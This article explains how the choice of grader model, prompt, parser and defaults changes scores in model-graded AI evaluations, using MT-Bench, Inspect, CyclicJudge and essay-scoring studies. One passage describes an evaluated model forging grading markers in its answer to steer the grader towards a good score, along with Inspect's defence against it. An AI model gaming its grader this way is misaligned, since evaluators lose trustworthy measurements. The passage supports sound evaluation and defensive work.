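# How the choice of grader and the grading instructions change scores in model-graded AI evaluations

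## What goes into a model-graded score

In a model-graded evaluation, one AI model scores the answers of another. Developers and researchers use this method when a test has no answer key that a program can check. A program can confirm that a model chose option B or that two formulas are equivalent, but it cannot reliably judge whether a summary leaves out something important or whether a reply to a dangerous request gives real help. In such cases, a language model or a person reads each answer and assigns a score.

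The evaluated model is the model whose answers are scored. The grader is the person, model or classifier that assigns the scores; when it is a language model, papers often call it a "judge" or an "autograder". A published score depends on several parts of the grading process as well as on the evaluated model, and changing any one of those parts can change the score even when the answers stay the same.

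### Why model grading spread

Human ratings are the usual standard for comparing chatbots on open-ended questions, but they are slow and expensive to collect. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a strong language model could replace the human raters. They wrote MT-bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, roleplay and math, and collected about 3,000 expert votes on models' answers. They also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put the same question to two anonymous models and choose the better reply. GPT-4's preferences matched the human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

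Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE measure how closely an answer's wording overlaps with a reference text, which works poorly when a question has many good answers. A language model could instead grade thousands of open-ended answers quickly and give a written reason for each grade. The method soon reached standard software. The *prompt* module of LangChain, a widely used library for building applications on language models, includes *SCORING_TEMPLATE*, a scoring prompt based on the 2023 paper. It instructs the grader to write a short explanation and then rate the answer from 1 to 10 in a fixed format.

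The 80% figure describes particular graders, prompts and questions, so it does not carry over to a new grader with new instructions. Few researchers seem to check their own graders against human judgment. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of papers on natural language generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies with a language-model grader explicitly validated it this way. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also note that the field has no standard design for such graders, and that researchers typically choose the prompt, rating scale and model by intuition.

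### Forms of grading

In single-answer grading, the grader receives one question and one answer and returns a score or a category. In pairwise comparison, it receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Either form can include a reference answer, a solution that the test's author considers correct.

Comparing every pair of models takes much more work as the number of models grows, because the number of pairs grows with its square. Ten models make 45 pairs, and 100 make 4,950. Comparing each model with a single fixed baseline avoids this growth. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes *Arena-Hard* as a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, in which GPT-4 compares each model's answer with one from a different version of GPT-4. The order of the two answers can also affect the verdict, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison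 twice with the positions swapped and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

Single-answer grading gives each model its own score without comparing answers in pairs. Zheng and colleagues warned in 2023 that these absolute scores would probably fluctuate more than pairwise results if the grader model changed. For example, a grader that takes one point off every answer lowers every single-answer score but still prefers the same answer in each pair. Single-answer scores can also be used to produce pairwise results. Reward models give each answer a separate numerical score, and *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for graders, treats the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one.

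A reference answer matters most when the grader might get the question wrong. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two models' answers to 10 math questions in both orders, which gave 20 judgments. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of the 20. A prompt for step-by-step reasoning cut this to 6, and a reference answer cut it to 3, which is a large drop but in a very small sample. In at least one case, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately, but the wrong answers it was grading misled it. If nobody has written a reference, the grader can produce its own. The Arena-Hard prompt has the grader answer the question before it assesses the two candidates, though a mistake in the grader's answer can carry over into the verdict.

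Many tests of behavior have no correct answer to give the grader, so the grader uses a rubric, a written description of what counts as good or bad. Under a rubric for sycophancy, for example, the grader might mark an answer as correct if it challenges a user's false belief. The rubric therefore largely defines the construct, the property that the score should measure.

### From one answer to a published number

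The documentation for Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers each step. Several of Inspect's scorers need no grader, such as one that checks whether a target phrase appears in the answer and another that tests whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent. For open-ended answers, UK AISI's *Scorers* recommends a model-graded scorer called `model_graded_qa`.

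Suppose a test question asks for the capital of France, and the evaluated model replies with a paragraph about French history that mentions Paris. The test's author has supplied a criterion, which in the example from UK AISI's *Model Grading* is "The answer should name Paris as the capital of France." Inspect inserts the question, the answer and the criterion into a grading template, a standard text with blanks. By default, the only parts of the conversation in the template are the original question and the model's final answer. An optional setting adds the rest of the conversation, which matters for an AI agent that worked through many steps, because otherwise the grader judges only its closing message.

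The template also includes instructions to reason about the answer and then finish with a grade, C for correct or I for incorrect. Test authors can also allow P for partial credit. The grader returns text, so Inspect needs a parser, here a search pattern that finds the last grade. Inspect then converts C to 1, P to 0.5 and I to 0.

When the parser finds no usable grade, Inspect leaves the answer unscored and drops it from the average. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four test items: one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one software error during scoring and one unreadable verdict. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5, because only the first two items count. If the unreadable verdict counted as incorrect, accuracy would be one third. The gap is usually smaller in real runs, but with 60 correct answers, 30 incorrect ones and 10 unreadable verdicts, accuracy is still 67% if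 the unreadable verdicts are dropped and 60% if they count as incorrect. Dropping them is reasonable if they occur at random, but less so if the grader tends to fail on a particular type of answer, such as very long ones, because the average then describes only the answers that were easy to grade. Inspect's log reports the number of unscored items alongside the metrics.

Some evaluations add a threshold. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* gives the example of a pass rate, the share of answers that score at least 0.5. For graders that return labels, OpenAI similarly lets the user list the labels that count as a pass. A threshold can magnify a small difference between graders. For example, three answers with scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 have a mean of 0.6, and two of them pass. A grader that scores each answer 0.1 lower reduces the mean to 0.5 but halves the pass rate, from two thirds to one third.

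The last step is to average the scores. If the evaluated model answers each question several times, Inspect by default averages the scores for each question first and then averages those results across questions.

A grader configuration is the grader's exact version together with its instructions, sampling settings, parser and any threshold. The instructions cover everything the grader is told: the task wording, the rubric, any examples, the rating scale and the output format. Sampling settings control how random the grader's output is. Microsoft takes much the same approach in PyRIT, its tool for probing AI systems for harmful behavior. According to Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics*, each scorer has an identity code computed from its complete configuration, including the prompt templates and the model. Two scorers that share a model but differ in their prompts therefore count as different scorers.

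### Defaults and version changes in Inspect

Inspect first looks for a grader named in the scorer's settings, then for a model assigned to the "grader" role for that run. If it finds neither, it uses the model being evaluated, according to UK AISI. Users can choose to make the role compulsory, in which case a missing grader produces an error.

The grader also runs at its provider's default settings, often with no fixed seed and a temperature of around 1.0, which allows considerable randomness. The grade for a borderline answer can therefore change from one run to the next. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but doesn't always eliminate it, and may require changing something else. For example, GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, reasons by default, and Inspect ignores the temperature setting while an OpenAI model is reasoning. UK AISI's example therefore turns the reasoning off,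 which makes the grades more repeatable but also changes the grader.

The default template has changed too. UK AISI's older documentation lists four pieces of text that Inspect passes to a template: the question, the criterion, the answer and the instructions. The current version adds a random code, which Inspect generates for each grading request and attaches to the markers around each field. Without the code, an evaluated model could end its answer with a forged marker, followed by text that steers the grader towards a good grade. Inspect creates the code after the model has answered, so the model cannot include it in a forged marker. The new default prompts are about 150 tokens longer than the old ones. Because no two requests are identical, Inspect cannot reuse stored grader responses, and scoring the same answers again may not reproduce the original grades.

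UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists other changes made that year to how Inspect turns a grader's output into a score. The main ones are below.

| Date | Change | Earlier behavior |
|---|---|---|
| May 16 | The parser takes the last grade in the grader's output | An earlier grade, such as one quoted in the grader's reasoning, could count |
| July 8 | An unreadable verdict leaves the answer unscored | The answer counted as incorrect |
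| August 16 | A final grade outside the permitted letters leaves the answer unscored | The parser could fall back on a permitted letter from earlier in the text |
| September 2 | A panel, meaning several graders whose scores Inspect combines, needs a strict majority | The most common grade won, and the order of the graders broke ties |
| September 29 | A bug fix ensures the correct grader when one task runs on several models without a grader role | Inspect could use the wrong model as grader |

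Most of these are clear improvements, but each can alter a score even if the evaluated model is unchanged. UK AISI noted with the August update that re-scoring existing logs might change both the metrics and the number of scored answers. Readers need more detail than "graded with Inspect" to compare a report's results with others.

### When the grader is a confounder

In statistics, a confounder is a variable that influences an outcome and differs between the groups being compared, so its effect mixes with the effect being studied. The grader always influences the score, but it is a confounder only when the scores being compared come from different graders.

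A simple formula makes the distinction clearer. Let severity be a grader's tendency to score lower than other graders on the same answers. If grader *g* scores model A and grader *h* scores model B, then:

score difference = [quality(A) − quality(B)] − [severity of *g* on A − severity of *h* on B]

The first bracket is what the reader wants to know. When *g* and *h* are different graders, the second bracket includes the difference between them. Adding more test questions makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate still includes that difference.

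Vaugrante and Hagendorff warn that two studies can reach different conclusions about the same facts if design choices alter a grader's verdicts. They cite a 2025 paper by Beyer and colleagues as showing that, in safety evaluations, inconsistent choices of evaluator are enough to make results incomparable across papers. The same problem arises when a single team tests one model in spring and its successor in autumn, if the provider has updated the grader or the team has upgraded its software in between. A team that ran Inspect in June and again in August, for example, would have counted unreadable verdicts as incorrect the first time and excluded them the second.

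If a researcher runs Inspect on five models and names no grader, each model grades its own answers, so the grader changes every time the evaluated model does. The researcher cannot tell from the scores alone whether the top model gave better answers or graded more leniently. This would be true even if no model favored its own work. A researcher who has kept the answers can easily fix this by naming one grader and scoring them all again.

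A leaderboard that uses the same grader configuration throughout does not have this problem. Arena-Hard, for example, uses one GPT-4 grader and one baseline for every entry, so a change of grader cannot explain a gap between two models. The grader can still be biased: in the formula, *g* and *h* are now the same, but the second bracket disappears only if that grader is equally severe on both models. Zheng and colleagues showed one way this can fail. They took 23 answers containing numbered lists and padded each with a rephrased copy of its own list, adding no new information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. A leaderboard with Claude-v1 or GPT-3.5 as its grader would have favored long-winded models, even if it applied the same rules to every entry.

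Scoring all the models with the same grader fixes a confounded comparison, but it doesn't remove the grader's own bias. Repeating the measurement with that grader reproduces the bias, so detecting it requires outside evidence, such as a different grader or human labels. Scores also become confounded again if a leaderboard's operators switch to a newer grader and apply it only to new entries.

Human graders can also be a confounder or a biased instrument. They are a confounder if one group of annotators rates model A and a stricter group rates model B. They are a biased instrument if the same group rates both models but prefers confident or lengthy answers. People also don't agree closely on every construct. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had 10 people rate each sentence in one set for sentiment and 15 people rate each sentence in another set for toxicity. Agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha,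 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, was 0.86 for sentiment but only 0.68 for toxicity. Scores on a construct like toxicity therefore depend on who the raters are and how many there are.

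## How to tell whether the grader outweighs the model

To find out whether the choice of grader affects scores more than the choice of model does, an evaluation team has to measure both effects on the same data. Researchers do this in several ways, and the same scores can look alarming on one measure and harmless on another.

### Points, shares and ranks

The most direct method is to grade the same answers with different graders and measure how many points each model's score moves. If a model's score moves by 1.2 points and the top two models are only 0.2 points apart, changing the grader affects the score more than switching between those two models does. However, the result depends on the choice of graders, and one very harsh grader can widen the range considerably.

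A share of variance uses all the scores instead of only the extremes. The usual statistic is eta squared, the sum of squares for one factor divided by the total sum of squares (Lakens, 2013, *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*). A sum of squares adds up squared distances from an average. An eta squared of 0.35 for graders means that differences between graders account for 35% of the variation in the scores. Lakens warns that these shares are hard to compare between studies because the total depends on what each study varied.

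For a leaderboard, the order may be all that matters. A researcher can count the pairs of models that swap places under a new grader, or check whether the top model changes. Kendall's tau summarizes the pair counts. It is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and −1 when they disagree on every pair, so a tau of 0.6 with no ties means 20% of pairs are reversed. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), replacing a Gemini grader with a Claude one reversed about 8 of 45 model pairs on Arena-Hard in one comparison and about 13 in another, mostly in the middle of the leaderboard. Rankings on other benchmarks change much less. *TutorCaseBench* (2026), a test of AI tutors, ranked 11 models in nearly the same order under three graders, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 0.97.

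### Splitting a score into its parts

A simple equation explains why these measures can disagree:

score = overall mean + model + grader + model-by-grader + noise

The overall mean is the average score across all models and graders. The model term is one model's average minus the overall mean. The grader term, or grader main effect, is one grader's average minus the overall mean. It shifts every evaluated model's score equally, and is positive for a lenient grader and negative for a severe one. The model-by-grader term, or interaction, is the additional amount by which a grader raises or lowers one particular model's score. Noise is chance variation, such as differences between an evaluated model's attempts at the same task.

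Suppose the overall mean is 7, a model is 0.5 points better than average and a grader is 1 point stricter than average. The main effects predict a score of 6.5. If the grader gives 6.9, the remaining 0.4 is interaction, noise or both.

When the same grader scores two models, the grader term cancels out of the difference between their scores, so only the grader-model interaction and noise can distort the ranking. The term does not cancel when a team compares a score with a fixed pass mark, a human average or a result from another grader.

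Kishore (2026) makes the same distinction formally in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial for researchers who grade language learners' writing with AI models. Relative error includes only the components that can change the order of the scored items, while absolute error also includes the components that move all the scores up or down. These two kinds of change also need different fixes when a team replaces its grader. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends recalibrating the old scores if the new grader only moves all the scores up or down, but scoring the answers again if their ranks have changed, because no single conversion formula can recover the new order.

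An interaction between grader and model can change the models' ranking, but it doesn't have to. Plant breeders face a similar problem because crop varieties respond differently to different environments. *A framework for simulating genotype-by-environment interaction using multiplicative models* (Bančič, Gorjanc and Tolhurst, 2024) separates "crossover" interactions, which change the varieties' ranks, from "non-crossover" ones, which change only the size of the gaps between them. Likewise, a grader that uses a narrow part of the scale can shrink the gap between two models without reversing their order.

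### Five models grade each other

The data in *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) make it possible to estimate each part. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B each answered the 80 MT-Bench questions 10 times. Each model also graded the answers of all five, including its own, on a scale from 1 to 10.

The 25 scores in the table below are theirs. The averages in the last row and column are simple means of those scores.

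| Evaluated model | Qwen as grader | Llama as grader | GPT as grader | Gemini as grader | Claude as grader | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 | 8.75 |
| GPT | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 | 8.72 |
| Claude | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 | 8.61 |
| Llama | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 | 7.86 |
| Qwen | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 | 7.13 |
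| Average | 7.96 | 8.79 | 7.55 | 8.99 | 7.79 | 8.22 |

Switching the grader from Gemini to Claude produces an almost pure main effect. The Gemini model's score falls by 1.20 points and the GPT model's by 1.22, so the Gemini model's lead barely changes, from 0.17 to 0.19. Using GPT as the grader produces an interaction, because the GPT model then leads by 0.47.

The main effect matters a lot if a developer has set a pass mark. If the required average were 8.5, for example, the Claude model would pass under the Llama, Gemini and Claude graders and fail under the other two.

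On the diagonal of the table, each model grades itself, as happens in Inspect when a user names no grader. Ranked by these scores alone, Llama would come second with 8.71, ahead of GPT and Claude, although its average across all five graders puts it a distant fourth. Llama grades leniently, while GPT and Claude grade strictly, and these differences no longer cancel when each model is graded only by itself.

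### Calculating the shares

The percentages in this part are new calculations from the 25 published scores. They do not appear in the paper by Zhu and colleagues.

The calculation starts with the distance between each model's average score and the overall mean of 8.22. Gemini, for example, is 0.54 above the mean and Qwen is 1.09 below it. Squaring the five distances, adding them and multiplying by five (because each model appears in five cells) gives a sum of squares of 10.0 for models. The same steps for the graders' averages give 8.1. The total sum of squares for all 25 scores is 23.3, which leaves 5.2 for the interaction between model and grader.

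| Models included | Model | Grader | Model-by-grader, including noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 43% | 35% | 22% |
| Gemini, GPT and Claude only | 1% | 94% | 6% |

The second row does not total exactly 100% because of rounding. With one average per cell, the calculation cannot separate interaction from noise, but the noise is probably small. The paper's estimates imply that noise in an average of 80 scores has a variance of about 0.01, compared with about 0.33 for interaction and noise together.

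Across all five models, the model matters somewhat more than the grader. Among the three strongest models, the grader matters more. Those models' averages span only 0.14 points, from 8.61 to 8.75, while the graders' averages for them span 1.77. The result changes because excluding Llama and Qwen removes most of the variation between models, not because the graders become more erratic.

Whether the grader outweighs the model therefore depends on which models a team compares. A grader that easily separates a 2024 model with 7 billion parameters from a much stronger one may be useless for choosing between two leading models. The averages of the top three models are even closer together than the interaction alone would predict (the mean square is 0.026 for models and 0.042 for the interaction), so these data give little reason to expect a new set of graders to rank them in the same order.

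The shares and the ranking also depend on the choice of graders. With only GPT, Gemini and Claude as graders, the shares for all five evaluated models become about 70% for models, 28% for graders and 2% for interaction. GPT also moves into first place, averaging 8.96 to Gemini's 8.92. So a small panel can pick a different winner from a larger one even when the interaction share falls from 22% to 2%.

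Eta squared describes only the 25 scores in the table. To generalize to similar models and graders, a researcher would instead estimate variance components, which correct each main effect for the interaction mixed into it. For the full table, these are about 40% for models, 31% for graders and 30% for interaction. Five models and five graders are a very small sample for such estimates. For example, using simulated data with three graders, Kishore estimated the variance between graders as 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

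### What happens to the order

The graders disagree less about the models' order than one might expect from the variance shares. Five graders and 10 pairs of models give 50 comparisons with the panel's order, and eight of these are reversed. Five of the reversals are among the top three models, and the other three occur because Qwen ranks its own answers above those of GPT, Claude and Llama.

Most of the interaction in the full table comes from differences in how widely the graders spread their scores. Qwen's scores for the five models span 0.15 points and Llama's span 0.67, while those of the other three graders each span about 2.6 or 2.7. Fitting a separate straight line for each grader, relating its scores to the models' averages, captures these differences in spread and accounts for about 93% of the interaction. About two thirds of the rest comes from the GPT grader, which ranks its own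 answers first.

Much of this interaction is what breeders call non-crossover, meaning that it changes the size of the gaps between models but not their order. But a very narrow spread of scores can still make a ranking less reliable. Qwen's scores are so close together that its fitted line is almost flat, so small differences decide the order.

First place is the least stable position on the leaderboard. Gemini has the highest average score across the panel, but the Llama grader gives the highest score to Claude and the GPT grader gives it to GPT. Zhu and colleagues drew repeated samples from their data, each time choosing one grader at random to score five answers per question. The winner differed from the panel's in 51% of samples. If only the Llama and GPT graders, two of the five, disagreed with the panel, the figure would be about 40%. It is probably higher because the Qwen grader scores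 Gemini's answers almost the same as Qwen's own, so its winner changes between samples.

The panel's winner is only a reference point, because Gemini leads GPT by 0.03 points and the panel average includes any bias that all five graders share. If a single grader picks a different winner, that is evidence that the result is unstable, but it doesn't show which model is better.

### Close models in larger experiments

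A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) studied 42 systems, made from 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Nine graders scored the answers from 0 to 5. On MT-Bench questions, differences between systems made up 4.5% of the variance in scores. Among configurations of ten current frontier models, they made up 2.8%.

These figures are much lower than the 43% above, but they are shares of a different total. Anand divided up the variance in individual scores, which also vary by question and by chance. The 25 scores from Zhu and colleagues are averages, and averaging removes most of that variation. This is the problem Lakens describes, and it makes a claim such as "the grader explains 35% of the variance" hard to interpret without knowing what the researcher analyzed.

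Some tests separate close models better than others. On Arena-Hard questions, the share for systems was still 15.7% among the frontier models. But neighboring systems in the top ten had true averages only about 0.01 points apart, and Anand estimated that a single grader would reverse their order 45% to 49% of the time.

Published improvements are also often small. Anand found 17 papers whose MT-Bench improvements could be converted to the 0–5 scale, and the median improvement was 0.17 points. With 80 questions, one grader could reliably detect only differences of about 0.54 points or more, and all 17 improvements were smaller than that. This threshold is probably too strict for many of the papers, because the nine graders included an old model and a deliberately weak one, and they used a general rubric even though MT-Bench's own instructions separated the systems better.

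### Why more test questions do not remove the offset

A common response to an uncertain score is to add more questions. Zhu and colleagues derived a formula that shows how much this helps. They define a grader's offset as the difference between its average score for a model and the panel's average for the same model. The variance of the model's overall score is then:

variance = σ²(question)/n + σ²(answer)/(n × m) + σ²(residual)/(n × m × K) + [σ²(grader)/K] × (P − K)/(P − 1)

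Here *n* is the number of questions, *m* is the number of answers per question, and *K* is the number of graders chosen at random from a panel of *P*. Each σ² is the variance from one source. Question variance measures how much a model's performance changes between questions, and answer variance measures how much it changes between attempts at the same question. The residual includes the grader's randomness and shifts in its scoring on particular questions and answers. The final fraction adjusts for drawing graders from a limited panel, and equals 1 with a single grader and 0 when the team uses the whole panel.

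The first three terms shrink as *n* grows, but the last does not contain *n*. The table below applies the formula to the paper's estimates for GPT-5.2 on MT-Bench, with one answer per question. The columns for 800 questions and for two graders are hypothetical calculations.

| Source | Variance of a single score | 80 questions, one grader | 800 questions, one grader | 80 questions, two graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
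| Question | 0.634 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Answer | 0.076 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Residual | 0.564 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Grader offset | 0.339 | 0.339 | 0.339 | 0.127 |
| Total | | 0.355 | 0.341 | 0.140 |

Averaging over 80 questions makes the effects of questions and chance almost irrelevant, although they look more important than the grader in the first column. The grader offset then accounts for about 96% of the variance of GPT-5.2's score, and for more than 94% with each of the five models.

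Ten times as many questions would reduce the typical error (the square root of the total) only from 0.60 to 0.58 points. A second grader would reduce it to 0.37. Using all five graders removes the offset relative to the panel, but not any bias they share. *CyclicJudge* rotates the graders to remove the same offset without having every grader score every answer.

The 94% figure describes uncertainty about one model's score when the grader is chosen at random from these five. It is not the grader's share of the differences between models, and its similarity to the 94% in the earlier table is a coincidence. A team that always uses the same grader will not see this variance when it repeats the test.

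The offset also combines the two parts of severity, the main effect and the interaction, because Zhu and colleagues estimate it separately for each evaluated model. As a rough estimate from the 25 scores, about 61% of the offset variance comes from the main effect, which cancels when one grader scores every model. The other 39% or so comes from the interaction, which does not cancel.

More data from the same grader will not remove the interaction either. When Zhu and colleagues raised the number of answers per question from 5 to 50, a single grader still picked a different winner from the panel's in 49% to 51% of samples. Anand expresses the limit as a ceiling on reliability, where 1 would mean that graders agree perfectly about the differences between systems:

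maximum reliability with one grader = model variance / (model variance + interaction variance)

The ceiling does not depend on the number of questions, so adding questions could only bring the result closer to it. On MT-Bench questions, using better graders raised the ceiling from 0.60 for the full set of nine to 0.80 for the six current-generation ones.

In one experiment, this problem was much smaller with pairwise comparison. Anand had four graders compare 12 systems with a fixed baseline on 24 questions, in both orders, and the estimated ceiling rose to 0.986. The graders apparently agreed more on which answer was better than on how many points it deserved. Using both orders mattered because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

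### A benchmark with large offsets and a stable order

*MindEval* shows that large grader offsets don't always change a ranking. Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025) designed the benchmark with licensed clinical psychologists to test how well language models support a simulated patient over a long conversation. Zhu and colleagues used the same five models as on MT-Bench, both to hold the conversations in 50 scenarios and to grade them from 1 to 5 on qualities such as empathy, safety and clinical appropriateness.

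The graders' averages ranged from 3.23 to 4.27, a spread of about a quarter of the available scale, compared with about a sixth on MT-Bench. Yet four of the five graders ranked the models in the same order: Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama and Qwen. The fifth, Qwen, placed GPT and Gemini above Claude. A randomly chosen grader therefore picked a different winner from the panel's about 20% of the time, and more data did not change this.

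The same calculation gives 63% of the variation to models, 20% to graders and 17% to interaction. The interaction share is close to the 22% on MT-Bench, so it cannot explain the difference in stability by itself. The size of the top model's lead is a better explanation, since Claude leads by 0.50 points on the panel average and Gemini leads by 0.03 on MT-Bench.

Some of the interaction between grader and model also reinforces the ranking. Claude is the strictest grader on average, but it gives its own conversations 4.84, 0.41 above the panel's average for them. This looks like self-preference, but it doesn't change which model comes first, because the Llama, GPT and Gemini graders also put Claude first.

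The size of the gaps between models doesn't fully explain why their order is stable on MindEval, though. GPT and Gemini are only 0.08 points apart, and all five graders still score GPT higher. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the specialized rubric leaves less room for graders to reward a familiar style, which is plausible but untested. They also point to the lower variation between scenarios and attempts, but this seems less convincing because the graders on MT-Bench still disagreed after each had scored 800 answers per model.

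The graders' severity also differed between the two benchmarks. Gemini was the most lenient grader on MT-Bench, 0.77 points above the overall mean, but on MindEval it was 0.16 points below. A team therefore cannot measure a grader's offset on one benchmark and subtract it from the scores on another.

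## Replacing the grader while the answers stay fixed

Changing the grader while keeping the answers and instructions the same can change the level of the scores, the order of the evaluated models and the verdicts on individual answers. One of these can change while another stays the same. For example, two graders could disagree on 40 of 100 answers and still pass 60 each. A developer choosing which answers to fix would then get quite different lists from the two graders.

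### How human raters differ

Researchers in educational testing have studied this problem in human raters for about a century. The errors they look for include severity, halo and drift. Halo occurs when a rater's overall impression of a piece of work affects the scores for its separate qualities. For example, a teacher who admires an essay's argument might give it a higher mark for grammar than it deserves. Drift is a change in a rater's standards over time, so the same essay might get a lower mark in June than in May.

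Common measures of agreement can miss these errors. If one teacher gives every essay 10 points less than another teacher, the correlation between their marks is still 1. Severity is also hard to measure in people because each rater usually scores only some of the essays, so a low average may reflect weak essays rather than a strict rater. It is easier to measure in language models because every model can score every essay.

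### Twelve graders and the same essays

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested 12 models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen for all three errors. Sunkavalli preregistered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. The models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and 11 also scored 1,400 English essays from the public ASAP collection. Each model scored each essay three times with the same rubric. The audit cost about $460.

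On ENEM's scale from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient of the 12 graders, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. All 12 had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so a team that chose its grader by correlation would have seen little difference between these two. The 219-point difference between their averages doesn't depend on the human scores, which came from essay-correction websites. The collection doesn't identify the human raters, so a grader that scores lower than they did isn't necessarily too strict.

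Differences between the essays and their prompts accounted for 60% of the variance in scores. The grader main effect accounted for 17%, the interaction between grader and essay or prompt for 15%, and differences between repeated scores for 8%. Applying Anand's formula for the maximum reliability with one grader to essays instead of AI systems gives about 0.80.

Each English essay also had scores from two trained human raters. On each of the four essay sets, the two human averages differed by no more than 1% of the scale, while the graders' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. This comparison exaggerates the contrast because the range of 11 averages tends to be wider than the gap between two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The graders' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times the one implied by the human pair. A single pair is weak evidence of how much trained raters differ,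 and it would understate the differences if each set of human scores came from several people. All 11 graders also averaged below the humans on all four sets.

With a pass mark of 600 on ENEM, 56% of all the essays passed under the human scores but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite. For one set of English essays, Sunkavalli used one human rater's scores as the standard. Of all the essays in that set, 4% passed under that rater but failed under the other human rater. The share for the median model was 66%.

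The offsets did not carry over from one set of essays to another. Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient grader on the Portuguese essays, but it scored the English essays below the human raters by an average of 19% of the scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest grader in Portuguese and the sixth strictest of 11 in English. Rewording the English rubric also changed the graders' order, so some of these differences may come from the instructions.

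Severity can also depend on the quality of the essay. On the Portuguese essays, the graders seemed generous to weak writers and harsh on strong ones, but this pattern can arise by chance. Some essays get a low human score partly through bad luck, and a second score for those essays will tend to be higher whoever gives it. To avoid this problem, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one human rater's scores and compared the graders' scores with the other rater's. The pattern remained on two of the four sets, disappeared on one and reversed on the other. Where it occurs, adding a fixed number of points to every score would not correct it.

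The results on halo are less clear. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation between an essay's sub-scores that remained after accounting for the essay's overall quality and the rater's severity. The preregistered test compared graders on the Portuguese essays with people on the English ones, and it suggested slightly more halo in the graders. A second check compared both on the same essays and sub-scores, and the graders showed less halo. On one set the median was 0.19 for the graders, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two people, and on the other it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli ran this check only after seeing the first result and considers the question open. Asking for each sub-score in a separate request roughly halved the halo in six cheaper graders.

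### Bias towards particular systems

When graders score answers from AI systems instead of students' essays, a grader's average severity matters less than whether it is unusually lenient or harsh toward one system. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, made an early large-scale attempt to measure this. They scored 63 systems' answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts with 48 graders: 10 language models with four prompt formats each, and eight reward models. For every pair of systems, they compared each grader's win rate with the win rate in human votes on Chatbot Arena.

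A grader's bias towards system A is the average, over all A's opponents, of this difference:

difference = grader's win rate for A − human win rate for A

The bias measure needs a correction because some graders exaggerate differences that people also see. When people preferred the stronger system about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to choose it more than 90% of the time. Without a correction, such a grader would seem biased towards every strong system and against every weak one. Gera and colleagues therefore fitted a curve for each grader that predicts its win rate from the human one, and measured bias as the gap between the grader's actual win rate and the predicted one. Suppose people prefer A 80% of the time, the curve predicts 90% and the grader chooses A 94% of the time. The corrected bias is then 4 percentage points instead of 14.

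Many of the graders shared the same biases. Most strongly favored the model Athene-70B and often ranked it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank among the graders was 38th. Graders whose bias varied more between systems tended to produce rankings further from the human one (a correlation of −0.56).

These results are from 2024. The human votes and the answers came from different prompts on similar topics, so some of the apparent bias may reflect the difference in prompts. Later studies often don't use human votes. Comparing each grader with a panel of graders, as Zhu and colleagues did, is much cheaper but could miss a bias the graders share, like the one towards Athene-70B.

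Gera and colleagues also checked whether language models favored their own answers. They found some cases but no consistent effect. Much of the later work is an attempt to explain why the results vary so much.

### Measuring self-preference

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to favor its own answers more than their quality justifies. Comparing the scores a grader gives itself and other models cannot measure this, because a strong model's answers may be better. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 gave its own answers an average of 4.88 and other models' answers 3.79. Across ten graders, the gap ranged from 1.09 points in favor of their own answers to 0.90 points against them. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the experiment controlled for confounders.

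One way to control for quality is to compare answers that are equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* with 20 models, which each answered 100 questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers to the same question as equal if their scores were within 0.25 points of each other. In a check on 1,000 answers, chosen to include many close cases, this method agreed with human experts 79.8% of the time about which pairs were equal.

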